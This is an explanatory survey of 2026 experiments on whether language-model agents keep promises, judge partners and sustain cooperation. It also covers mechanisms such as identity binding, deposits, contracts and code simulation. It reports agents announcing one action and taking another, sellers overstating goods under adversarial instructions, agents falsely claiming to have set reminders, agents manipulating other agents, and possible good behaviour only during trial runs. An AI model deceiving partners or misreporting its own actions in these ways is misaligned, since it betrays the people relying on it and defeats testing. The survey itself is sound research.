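In the volunteer's dilemma, the rate at which GPT-5.2 broke agreements rose from 10 per cent in the first round to 38 per cent in the sixth, then stayed above 30 per cent. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave the volunteering to others.

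Agents that became more honest did not always cooperate more. In the public-goods game, an agent's average earnings are 5 plus half of the average contribution, so the payoffs show how much the agents contributed. By the last round, Claude's agents were contributing about two of their five tokens, up from none, while GPT-5.2's agents were contributing almost nothing and saying so. Both models' agents kept more than 90 per cent of their announcements in that round, but only Claude's groups had become noticeably better off.

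The same thing happened with Claude in the diner's dilemma. Its agents ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned the same low amount. The only change was that they stopped promising to order the cheap one.

### How Llama's broken announcements helped everyone

In the diner's dilemma, the cheap dish gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, and the expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Each of the five diners ends up with 3 if they all choose the cheap dish and 2 if they all choose the expensive one. But a diner that switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra cost, which is 1.2, so it is better off switching whatever the others order.

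GPT-5.2 and Llama agents went against their announcements about equally often in this game, but in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so they earned 2.00 each. Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99. If they had kept their word, they would all have ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.

A breach rate therefore doesn't measure harm, because it counts agents that do better than they promised along with agents that do worse. In the translation deal, a seller that promises a rough draft and delivers a polished text counts as a breach, though the buyer would have no complaint. Measuring harm requires comparing what the partner got with what it would have got if the agent had kept its word.

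Llama's agents rated their trust in one another at 1.07 out of 5 on average, slightly lower than GPT-5.2's agents did, even though their orders were cheap. The ratings seem to have depended on whether agents did what they said they would, even when doing something else benefited everyone.

It isn't clear why Llama behaved this way, but an older version, Llama 3.3, had done something similar in the first experiment. It ordered the cheap dish every time the experimenters told it that it had announced the expensive one. GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one. At the El Farol bar, Llama 4's agents announced that they would go and then stayed home, which earned them nothing and didn't harm anyone.

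### What happened when the models were mixed

Llama agents tended to order the cheap dish, which worked well when they played with each other but badly when they played with agents running on other models. Shi and colleagues placed a single agent in a group with four agents that ran on a different model. The table gives the average earnings per round in the diner's dilemma when the lone agent announced first.

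| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent earned | Others earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama lost every time, whether it was the lone agent or in the majority. Announcing last, after hearing everyone else, didn't help. A lone Llama that did so earned 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and lost 0.10 among Claude agents. The gaps appeared in the first round and had not closed by the tenth.

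Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating an announcement as a commitment and adjusting to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as non-binding. So when the other two promise to order the cheap dish, Llama orders it, and they take advantage of Llama.

This fits the groups with GPT-5.2, whose agents deceived in 79 per cent of their decisions, much better than it fits the groups with Claude. The four Claude agents deceived in only 14 per cent of decisions, so they mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered it. Yet Llama did worst in the groups with Claude. Judging by the payoffs, it ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds with Claude and about a third of the rounds with GPT-5.2. Llama apparently lost more by being generous to agents that openly refused to cooperate than by believing false promises.

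Whichever explanation is right, testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed the problem. A company that tested five Llama agents together would have seen them earn more than either of the other two models did in this game. It would have had to test them with other companies' agents to find out how badly they did against those agents.

The losses depended on the game as well. In the public-goods game, a lone Llama earned at most 0.36 less than the others. At the El Farol bar, a lone Claude earned 7.40 while the four Llamas around it earned 0.04. The Llamas stayed at home as usual, which left the bar to Claude, and they would have earned about the same without it, so the gap did not come from exploitation. The paper calls the differences at the bar minimal, which is true of what Llama lost but not of the payoffs it reports.

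### Agents that buy and sell

Marketplace deals are closer to the agreements that agents are likely to make in practice. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace where agents trade goods for individual users, as people do on eBay. A seller can exaggerate an item's condition or promise the same item to two buyers.

The researchers gave the selling agents adversarial instructions at several levels. At the first level, sellers didn't have the item or overstated its condition in 15 per cent of the deals they committed to. At the third level, the share rose to 33 per cent, and to 55 per cent for GPT-5.4. Most of the increase came from agents selling items they had never held. These results measure how well the agents serve a dishonest operator, which matters to buyers, but not how often an agent would cheat on its own initiative.

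The marketplace's records could list many of these deals as completed. The platform marks a transaction completed once the buyer and seller have both confirmed it, and a careless buying agent may confirm before anything has arrived.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied a market in which experts sell a service that customers can't judge for themselves, as in car repair. GPT-5.1 agents played both the experts and the customers. When they dealt with each other only once, they were generally much less successful than people at establishing cooperation.

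When the agents dealt over several rounds, the experts soon lowered their prices and customers entered the market. The experts then cheated frequently and mostly got away with it, because customers focused on prices and did little to punish dishonesty. The prospect of repeat business gave the experts little reason to be honest. Getting the agents to care about others' interests made them more honest. Prices were lower and efficiency was generally higher than in similar human markets, but fraud was more polarised.

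### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

Language-model agents also make promises they are unable to keep. If a chatbot with no scheduler tells a user "I will remind you tomorrow", no reminder will come, because the program doesn't run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues call this an empty commitment (*Empty Commitments*, 2026). It is an honest failure if the agent doesn't know it can't keep the promise.

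One study tested agents with 293 requests, such as reminders, callbacks and messages to send later. Four small open models had no tools and no information about when they would run. In 45.9 per cent of their replies, they promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they had not, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer and stronger model, did this in 4.4 per cent of its replies, and mostly declined or asked questions instead. Its figure is less certain than the smaller models' because GPT-6.1 Sol also graded the replies, including its own.

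Giving agents the right tool doesn't fully stop them from breaking promises. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder and then didn't set it, even though it could have.

Unlike a betrayal, an empty promise can be detected as soon as the agent makes it, by comparing the promise with the agent's tools. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling the small models when they would run and what they would remember cut their failures by nearly half where they had no suitable tool, but made no difference where they had a scheduler and didn't use it. Adding an instruction to use the tool or say no removed most failures, but the agents then refused more requests they could have carried out. Automatically checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones removed more failures and caused fewer needless refusals. A marketplace could similarly compare each order a seller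 accepts with the seller's stock.

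## Can language-model agents tell whom to trust, and does it help them?

To protect itself from unreliable partners, an agent has to identify them and then act on that knowledge. Three experiments from 2026 tested how well language models do this. The models were often right about whom to distrust, but this helped them less than one might expect.

### Measuring trust by what an agent pays to check

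*Trust Between AI Agents* puts four agents in an escape-room game. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers as a password. Agents can't see one another's answers, only which agents have endorsed an answer to each puzzle. In every round, an agent can do nothing, pay one of its four coins to solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, a random agent dies. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the other agents score zero.

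Three of the agents run on the same language model. The fourth is a program that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. The others never see its mistakes directly, but they can infer one when two agents endorse different answers or when a volunteer dies.

Some models check often no matter who their partner is, so the experiment compares each model with a version of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games. It measures trust as how many fewer checks a model makes when it can remember a partner's good record.

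The table gives the average number of checks per game by the three agents together.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

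With a reliable partner, the four larger models cut their checks by 58 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by about 40 per cent, though the paper is inconsistent about whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how often it checked.

### How trust broke and recovered

After a partner made a single mistake in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a perfect partner, but less than without memory. The ten correct games that followed didn't lead Gemini 3.1 Pro to check any less. Sonnet checked exactly as much as it did with a perfect partner, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that Sonnet reacts to a failure by checking the whole team again.

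When the partner earned trust for three games and then made mistakes in the next two, Sonnet checked more often, at 2.87 times per game, and Opus's rate rose to 2.51.

The models also differed in whom they checked. When a partner made one early mistake, GPT-5.1 directed 48 per cent of its checks at that partner, up from 7 per cent without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3 to 28 per cent, while Opus and Sonnet stayed at about a quarter.

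Two mistakes in a row changed that. When the partner was wrong in the first two games, Opus aimed 53 per cent of its checks at that partner and Sonnet 57 per cent. When the mistakes came in games one and five, the figures were 37 and 24 per cent. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so the timing of the mistakes affected whom the models suspected but not how much they checked.

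According to the paper, an agent that only counted mistakes would not behave this way. The behavior may still be sensible, because two failures in a row suggest a lasting fault more strongly than two isolated ones, which look more like bad luck.

Trust recovered more slowly than it had formed. The models checked their partner less as it kept answering correctly, but by the eleventh and last game most were still checking more than when they had checked least.

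### Why the most trusting agent won

GPT-5.1 cut its checks by the largest percentage and earned the most coins on all six schedules, although with a perfect partner it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 3.80 to 3.79. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest every time, about one coin per agent. The next table combines the five schedules on which the partner made mistakes. Its last column is each model's death rate multiplied by the share of its deaths that followed a wrong password.

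| Model | Checks per game | Agents that survived | Deaths because nobody volunteered | Agents killed by a wrong password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 84% | 68% of deaths | 5% of agents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 84% | 75% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 83% | 82% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.91 | 75% | 78% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 44% | 99% | under 1% |

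GPT-5.1 and Opus survived equally often, so GPT-5.1's lead over Opus came almost entirely from spending fewer coins. Flash lost because it spent nearly half its coins on checks and more than half its agents died. Nearly all of those deaths happened because nobody had volunteered a password.

Much of this depends on the rule that someone dies whenever nobody volunteers. Without that rule, if the agents behaved as before and eventually escaped, they would die only from wrong passwords. Flash, the most suspicious model, would then be the safest, losing fewer than 1 agent in 100 while GPT-5.1 lost about 5. GPT-5.1 would still earn more, roughly 3.2 coins per agent to Flash's 2.1, because checks cost money. But if each death cost the team an additional 25 coins or more, Flash would earn more.

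The results are therefore good evidence that constant checking is harmful when delay is dangerous, but they provide little evidence about work that can wait. They also don't show that forming trust raises the score. With a perfect partner, GPT-5.4-mini earned 3.44 coins and Sonnet 3.08, even though Sonnet had reduced its checking far more. Sonnet started from such a high level that it still checked almost twice as often as GPT-5.4-mini.

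### Scoring partners in a negotiation

The program in the escape room made mistakes but had nothing to gain from them. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave agents a partner that secretly worked against them.

Five parties, such as a delivery company, a city transport department and a couriers' guild, negotiate the terms of a project. They have to agree on one of four options for each of five issues. Each party has private scores for the options and a minimum total below which it prefers no deal. They take turns proposing a complete package, which passes if at least four of the five accept it, counting the proposer. If none passes within 15 rounds, there is no deal. The same five parties play 20 games in a row, each about a different project.

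One of the five is a blocker, which poses as an ordinary party but does best if there is no deal. In the terms used here it is malicious, though it prevents agreements rather than breaking them. The other four are honest, and every game has several packages that all four could accept and pass without the blocker.

Some of the honest parties were hard bargainers, instructed to reject any package that was only slightly better than no deal unless they had good evidence that the others would concede no more. The rest were pragmatic and took any reasonable package. One set of games had two hard bargainers and two pragmatic parties, and another had one hard bargainer and three pragmatic ones.

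After each game, every agent read the public record and gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. Agents carried these scores into the next game but not the record itself. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores:

- The agent used criteria of its own choosing.
- The agent applied a fixed set of measures, such as how often a party had rejected packages that failed by a single vote.
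- The agent only counted good and bad observations, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained change of demands, and a formula turned the counts into a score.

Under the formula, each game with any observations adds one unit of evidence, divided between good and bad in proportion to the counts. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight after every game. If *g* is the good evidence so far and *b* the bad,

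trust = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

The score starts at 0.5. A first game with three good observations and one bad one raises it to 0.58, and a second game with only bad observations lowers it to 0.43.

Sarker and colleagues counted the blocker as detected when an agent gave it a lower score than it gave anyone else, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. In the games with two hard bargainers, agents detected the blocker in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. No method was best for both of the main models. Over all 20 games, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the blocker about 98 per cent of the time with its own criteria and about 75 per cent with the fixed measures. Grok-4.1-Fast detected it 75 to 89 per cent of the time with its own criteria and about 96 per cent with the fixed measures. With the formula, the detection rate was between 89 and 96 per cent for both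 models.

Scores also depended on the role of the agent giving them. In one version of the experiment where Grok used its own criteria, its hard bargainers gave the blocker an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from its pragmatic agents. The agents' private notes suggest that hard bargainers often took constant rejection as a sign of reliability.

### Why good scores did not bring more deals

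In one condition, agents had no trust scores. In a second, they saw their scores and a short definition of them. In a third, they were also advised to treat an acceptable package from trusted parties as probably close to the best they could get, and to stop trying to win over a party whose vote was already lost.

Scores without advice did not significantly raise the number of deals for either model. The scores may have been too poor to be useful, or the agents may have used them badly. To find out which, Sarker and colleagues took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that had the advice. If the same scores then led to more deals, the first group must have used them badly. The researchers use the term "trust–agreement gap" for the difference between how often agents reach agreement and how often they could if they made the best use of the trust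 they already have. No experiment can try every possible piece of advice, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the gap.

The table gives the share of games that ended in a deal when there was one hard bargainer.

| How Grok's agents formed their scores | Scores only | Same scores, with advice | Gain in points | Advice from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 | 68.5% |
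| Fixed measures | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 | 68.5% |

All three gains were statistically significant. But with two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and might be due to chance.

Agents that had advice from the start also had it while forming their scores, and in some conditions these scores were more accurate. This made no clear difference to the number of deals. With the fixed measures, agents detected the blocker 98 per cent of the time instead of 93, but their deal rate was 7 points lower than that of agents using the older scores with the same advice.

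The gain of 30.5 points also overstates how much trust helps. Grok's agents reached a deal in 45.5 per cent of games when they had no scores, so the formula's scores without advice may have done some harm. The old scores with advice added 16 to 20.5 points compared with no scores.

Some of that may have come from the advice itself. When the researchers gave advised Grok agents random scores, the agents still reached a deal in 55.5 per cent of games, only 6 to 10.5 percentage points below the rate with real scores. When every score was fixed at 0.5, they reached a deal in 49 per cent. Real scores were clearly better than fixed ones, but the experiment is too small to show exactly how much knowing the blocker's identity contributed.

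The voting rule explains why unadvised agents could know who the blocker was and still fail. A package can pass with one rejection, but the blocker usually casts it, so each honest party effectively has a veto. A hard bargainer that rejects an acceptable package to get a better one therefore defeats it. In games with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90 per cent of the failed games among Gemini agents that had scores, and in up to 48 per cent among Grok agents. The hard bargainer had usually identified the blocker, but in only 0.8 per cent of these cases did it note in its private reasoning that the blocker's rejection made its own vote decisive.

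The advice told proposers explicitly that a package could survive only one rejection, so if they lost one vote, they had to satisfy everyone else. It therefore taught agents how voting worked in this game as well as how to use trust. Someone who wanted the same improvement in another negotiation would first have to work out what the agents were missing.

Advice did not measurably change how often Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement, with changes ranging from −3.5 to 4 points. When its hard bargainers cast a deciding rejection, they ignored their trust score or set it aside 74 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for Grok's. Some wrote that a hard bargainer had to reject the offer, so they may have put their role first. Different advice might have worked better. Gemini's trust scores were the most accurate in the bargaining task, but it never relaxed its checks in the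 escape room, so it may have more trouble acting on its judgement of partners than forming it.

Other models had little to gain from scores. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, they reached deals in about 95 per cent of games without any scores.

### Refusing good advice along with bad

The agents in the negotiation could see a number that summed up each partner's past. Judging partners may be harder without one. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that models made poor use of their past interactions with others and relied too much on other agents' opinions, even when those were wrong.

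In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) found a different problem: agents rejected almost everybody's advice. The simulation had 150 navigators crossing a simplified map of New York City, each trying to reach a destination without passing certain billboards. Another 100 agents tried to talk them into routes that passed the billboards. Navigators also advised one another, and none of them knew which kind of agent it was talking to.

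All the agents began as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. After each run of the simulation, the researchers retrained both kinds of agent on examples of good and bad behaviour. They measured gullibility as the share of suggestions to go to a billboard that a navigator followed at once, and over-refusal as the share of safe suggestions from other navigators that the navigator did not follow.

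The table compares the untrained navigators with the two most successful later versions.

| Navigators | Followed bad advice | Followed good advice | Passed a billboard | Reached destination | Reached it without passing a billboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.6% | 11.8% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 26 of 150 |
| Version 8 | 6.1% | 16.9% | 70.7% | 44.7% | 36 of 150 |
| Version 10 | 7.3% | 16.5% | 76.0% | 57.3% | 27 of 150 |

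Every version of the navigator refused more than 90 per cent of bad advice, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because they also refused 83 to 88 per cent of good advice. Untrained navigators were 1.8 times as likely to follow a good suggestion as a bad one, and version 8 was 2.8 times as likely, so the navigators could tell the two apart to some extent, and training helped. The 83 to 88 per cent figure is probably too high, because it counts every move to somewhere other than the suggested place as a refusal, even if the navigator already knew a better route.

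Version 8 was slightly less gullible than the untrained navigators and also slightly less likely to refuse good advice. Sinha and colleagues emphasise a different trade-off, between safety and reaching the destination. Version 8 passed the fewest billboards but reached its destination slightly less often than the untrained navigators. Version 10 reached it most often, but in 16 of its 17 extra arrivals it had passed a billboard on the way.

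How much over-refusal matters depends on how much good advice helps and bad advice harms. Suppose that 60 per cent of suggestions come from other navigators, roughly their share of the population, and that following a good suggestion gains 1 while following a bad one loses 1. A navigator that followed every suggestion would gain 0.2 per suggestion on average. Version 8 would gain about 0.08, so it would do better to trust everybody. If following a bad suggestion lost 2 instead, a navigator that followed everything would lose 0.2 on average, while version 8 would still gain about 0.05. A navigator that could tell good from bad perfectly would gain 0.6 in either case.

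Refusing bad advice at first also gave little lasting protection. Of the navigators that initially rejected a misleading suggestion, 84.6 per cent were later manipulated. Among those that met a misleading agent once, 56.6 per cent passed a billboard, compared with 94.8 per cent of those that met one several times. Repeated persuasion may well have made them give in. But a navigator that wanders further probably meets more misleading agents and has more chances to pass a billboard, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference persuasion caused.

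### What the experiments leave untested

In all three experiments, judging partners well helped agents mainly in their dealings with good partners. GPT-5.1 saved coins by not checking a reliable teammate, and Grok's negotiators gained by accepting more honest offers. The navigators rarely followed bad advice at once, so they had more to gain from good advice than from following even less bad advice. An agent that becomes suspicious of everyone after a betrayal gives up these benefits.

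No agent had anything of value at stake. The histories covered only 11 games in most versions of the escape room and 20 in the negotiation, and a trip across New York averaged about nine moves. These are too short to test whether a model can protect itself from an agent that behaves well for a long time before cheating.

The experiments also barely test partners that change their behaviour because others are judging them. The program in the escape room followed its schedule whatever the others thought of it. The blocker's instructions warned it that the others would judge its behaviour, and advised it to vote with the majority when its vote wouldn't change the result. But those instructions stayed the same in every game, and Sarker and colleagues leave adaptive blockers for future work. The misleading agents in New York adapted through retraining, but they learned to steer navigators, not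 to earn a good record first.

None of the unreliable partners was opportunistic, either. Deterring opportunistic agents could be the main benefit of keeping scores, but an experiment can't measure that benefit if the partner makes mistakes or does damage regardless of its score.

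## What can make an AI agent's promise believable?

An agent that cannot judge its partner's character can still rely on a promise if the partner would lose too much by breaking it. Some arrangements make a cheating agent more likely to face liability, and others reduce what it gains from a breach. Still others keep malicious agents away from the buyer or make checking easier.

### Tying an agent to a person or firm

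AI agents are not legal entities, so a court can only penalise the person or company behind one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", in which a service verifies who somebody is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name hidden from other agents and reveal it only after a breach, much as a number plate lets the authorities trace a driver who is anonymous to other road users.

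Identity binding raises the chance of liability, *p*. Suppose a buyer can trace 60 per cent of operators and wins 90 per cent of the cases it brings. Then *p* is 0.54, which is below the contract game's threshold of 0.75, so opportunists breach. If the buyer can trace 95 per cent of operators, *p* is about 0.86 and opportunists perform. Identity binding also lets buyers recover damages from some malicious sellers, but not from those that use stolen identities or have no money.

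Leaks of the same records can expose honest users, and less anonymity can deter whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues therefore don't recommend identity binding for every use of agents.

They also suggest certificates stating, for example, which tools an agent can use or whether a person reviews its actions. A good certificate lowers the share of malicious agents that a buyer meets. Suppose 10 per cent of sellers are malicious. If a certifier passes 20 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest, only 2.4 per cent of certified sellers are malicious. If it instead passes everyone who applies, and all the malicious sellers apply but only 30 per cent of the others do, 27 per cent of certified sellers are malicious.

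Something similar happened with TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. According to Chan and colleagues, it often didn't do the checks it claimed to do, and a 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

### Reputation when new names are cheap

A public record of past conduct makes breaking an agreement less profitable, but much less so if a cheat can freely take a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how such name changes affect cooperation.

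In their model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and its partner gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see what was done under each name, but not who is using it.

If players can't change their names, a simple rule keeps them all cooperating. They cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defect for one round against anyone who broke it. A player who cheats gains 1 immediately but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round, so cheating brings no net gain unless more than half the players leave each round.

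If names are free, an agent that cheats can take a new one and be treated like any other newcomer. The remedy is for established players to treat newcomers badly. Suppose one player in twenty is new each round, and veterans defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway to become veterans. A newcomer then earns −0.9 on average in its first round, while a veteran earns 1.05. A veteran that cheats gains 1 but loses more than that by starting again under a new name, so veterans stay honest.

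This hurts both honest newcomers and the group. A newcomer and a veteran together produce 1 instead of 2, so the group loses nearly 5 per cent of what full cooperation would yield. If three players in ten are new each round, the loss is 21 per cent. This matters for AI agents because operators can create new ones so quickly.

Players could avoid the dues if they all agreed to stop cooperating forever after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in large populations with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the dues do.

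They also consider charging for names or limiting each person to one. An entry fee lets players trust newcomers, but it excludes those who expect to gain little. A certifier could instead give each person one free, irreplaceable pseudonym for each marketplace, without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, because otherwise every new copy of an agent could claim its own.

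### Who is liable for what an agent agrees to?

Knowing who operates an agent helps only if the law holds that person to what the agent agreed to. Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person it would bind. The shop is therefore probably bound when its buying agent places an order within its instructions. It is less clear whether the shop is bound when the agent misreads its instructions or is tricked by another agent.

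In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute over mistaken trades made by computer programs. After a fault on Quoine's trading platform, B2C2's program sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine cancelled the trades. The court held that Quoine broke its contract by cancelling them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program only followed fixed rules. It is less clear whose knowledge should count when a language model chooses the terms itself.

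Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, to AI agents. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work less well on AI agents than on people, because AI agents act at great speed and scale and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

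Liability raises *p* and makes a breach more expensive for the operator. It affects the agent only through the operator, so it prevents breaches only as far as the operator can predict and control what its agent does.

### Deposits and contracts that enforce themselves

A deposit can deter a seller that nobody can trace. Suppose the seller saves $60 by sending junk, but forfeits its deposit if an arbiter recognises the junk. If the arbiter recognises junk half the time, a deposit of more than $120 makes cheating unprofitable. If the arbiter recognises it 80 per cent of the time, the deposit only has to exceed $75.

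Deposits also make it expensive to run many copies of a dishonest agent, since a hundred sellers would need to deposit $12,000 in total. A malicious seller may still accept the loss, but its deposit can compensate the victim. An honest seller that fails by mistake in 5 per cent of orders would lose an average of $3 per order if the arbiter confiscated its deposit for half of those failures. If confiscated deposits go to buyers, a dishonest buyer has a reason to report good files as junk.

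Escrow reduces the gain from breaking an agreement. A third party holds the buyer's payment until delivery, so a seller that sends recognisable junk doesn't get paid.

Software can take the third party's place. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, and it pays out automatically when its conditions are met. The other agent can read the program before agreeing to the deal. Chan and colleagues point out that a smart contract works only if it has a reliable digital source for the facts it depends on. In the translation deal, it could confirm that 1,000 files had arrived, but it would need an arbiter to judge the quality of the Finnish, and the arbiter might be wrong.

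*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied contracts between agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes payments that depend on what each agent does, and the contract takes effect only if all of them accept it. In the prisoner's dilemma from the translation deal, suppose an agent that defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2.5. Each agent then does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, defecting earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If the other defects, cooperating earns 2.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting.

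Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when only one agent can propose a contract and contracts can be detailed enough, self-interested agents that plan ahead reach the highest possible total reward. But the proposer keeps the entire gain, because it only has to offer the others what they would get by refusing. The guarantee no longer holds if two or more agents can propose contracts.

They tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one, apples grew only while a nearby river was clean, but cleaning it earned nothing, so a contract paid agents for each piece of waste they removed. In another, cars blocked an ambulance that lost 100 for every moment of delay, while each car lost only 1. The cars had no reason of their own to give way, but a contract let the ambulance pay them to.

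In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward in groups of every size. Agents that trained separately, or could only give each other rewards voluntarily, did much worse. In the river game with four or eight agents, agents with contracts also did poorly under ordinary training, perhaps because they had to choose between contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Training them on random contracts first largely solved this.

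The simulation collected every payment automatically, so no agent could break a contract. The researchers also designed each game's contracts by hand, leaving the agents to choose only the amount. The results therefore show what agents can gain when enforcement is certain, but not how to guarantee enforcement.

### Reading or running a partner's code

Software agents can also show each other their code. A program can be written to cooperate if its partner's program is identical to it, and to defect otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. An operator gains nothing by rewriting its copy to defect, because the other copy detects the change and defects too. The agreement needs no court to enforce it, but even an extra comma in one program would make both defect.

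A more forgiving program runs a copy of its partner and does whatever the copy does. If both programs do this, each keeps simulating the other and neither ever finishes. To prevent this, each program can cooperate without running the copy in, say, one case in ten, chosen at random. The chain of simulations then ends after ten steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every earlier one copies that choice. A partner that always defects gets 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

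Simulation can also help when only the buyer can do it. Take the contract game with no court, an *a* of 1 and a *b* of 1.5, and suppose that running a copy of the seller costs the buyer 0.05. Every opportunist would breach if buyers never simulated, but if buyers always did, every opportunist would perform and the simulations would be wasted. The balance is reached when buyers simulate 60 per cent of sellers and 5 per cent of sellers cheat. The buyer then earns 0.9 on average, but would not trade at all without simulation. The share of sellers that cheat in this balance equals the cost of a simulation divided by *a*, so cheaper simulation reduces cheating further.

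All of this depends on the copy behaving like the agent that will handle the order. A seller could show one program and run another, or add private instructions later. Language models can also give different answers to the same question. They might also detect a trial run and behave better during it. A marketplace that hosted both agents could at least confirm that the program the buyer tested was the one that took the order.

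### Four mechanisms tested on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of sustaining cooperation among language models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played every possible match-up three times in each of four games, making more than 50,000 decisions. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

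Three of the games were the prisoner's dilemma, a public-goods game and a trust game in which both players chose at once. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

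Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they changed partners every round and saw what the new partner had recently done. A mediator was a third party that played for anyone who delegated their move to it, following a plan everyone could read. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegated and defect if only one did. Contracts set payments between players for particular actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on them.

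The table gives average scores from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates). The last column shows the result after the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Six models in equal shares | After the better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
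| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed every round, although the models could see each new partner's record. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a good enough reputation system can in theory sustain full cooperation, so the models must have used the records badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet. Cooperation fell further when the models could also see the records of a partner's past partners, which should help them tell justified retaliation from cheating.

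Reputation also worked better when future rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Good records may therefore help less than designers hope in a marketplace where agents keep meeting strangers, even if no agent can change its name.

Contracts produced the highest average score, but the models did not benefit equally. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

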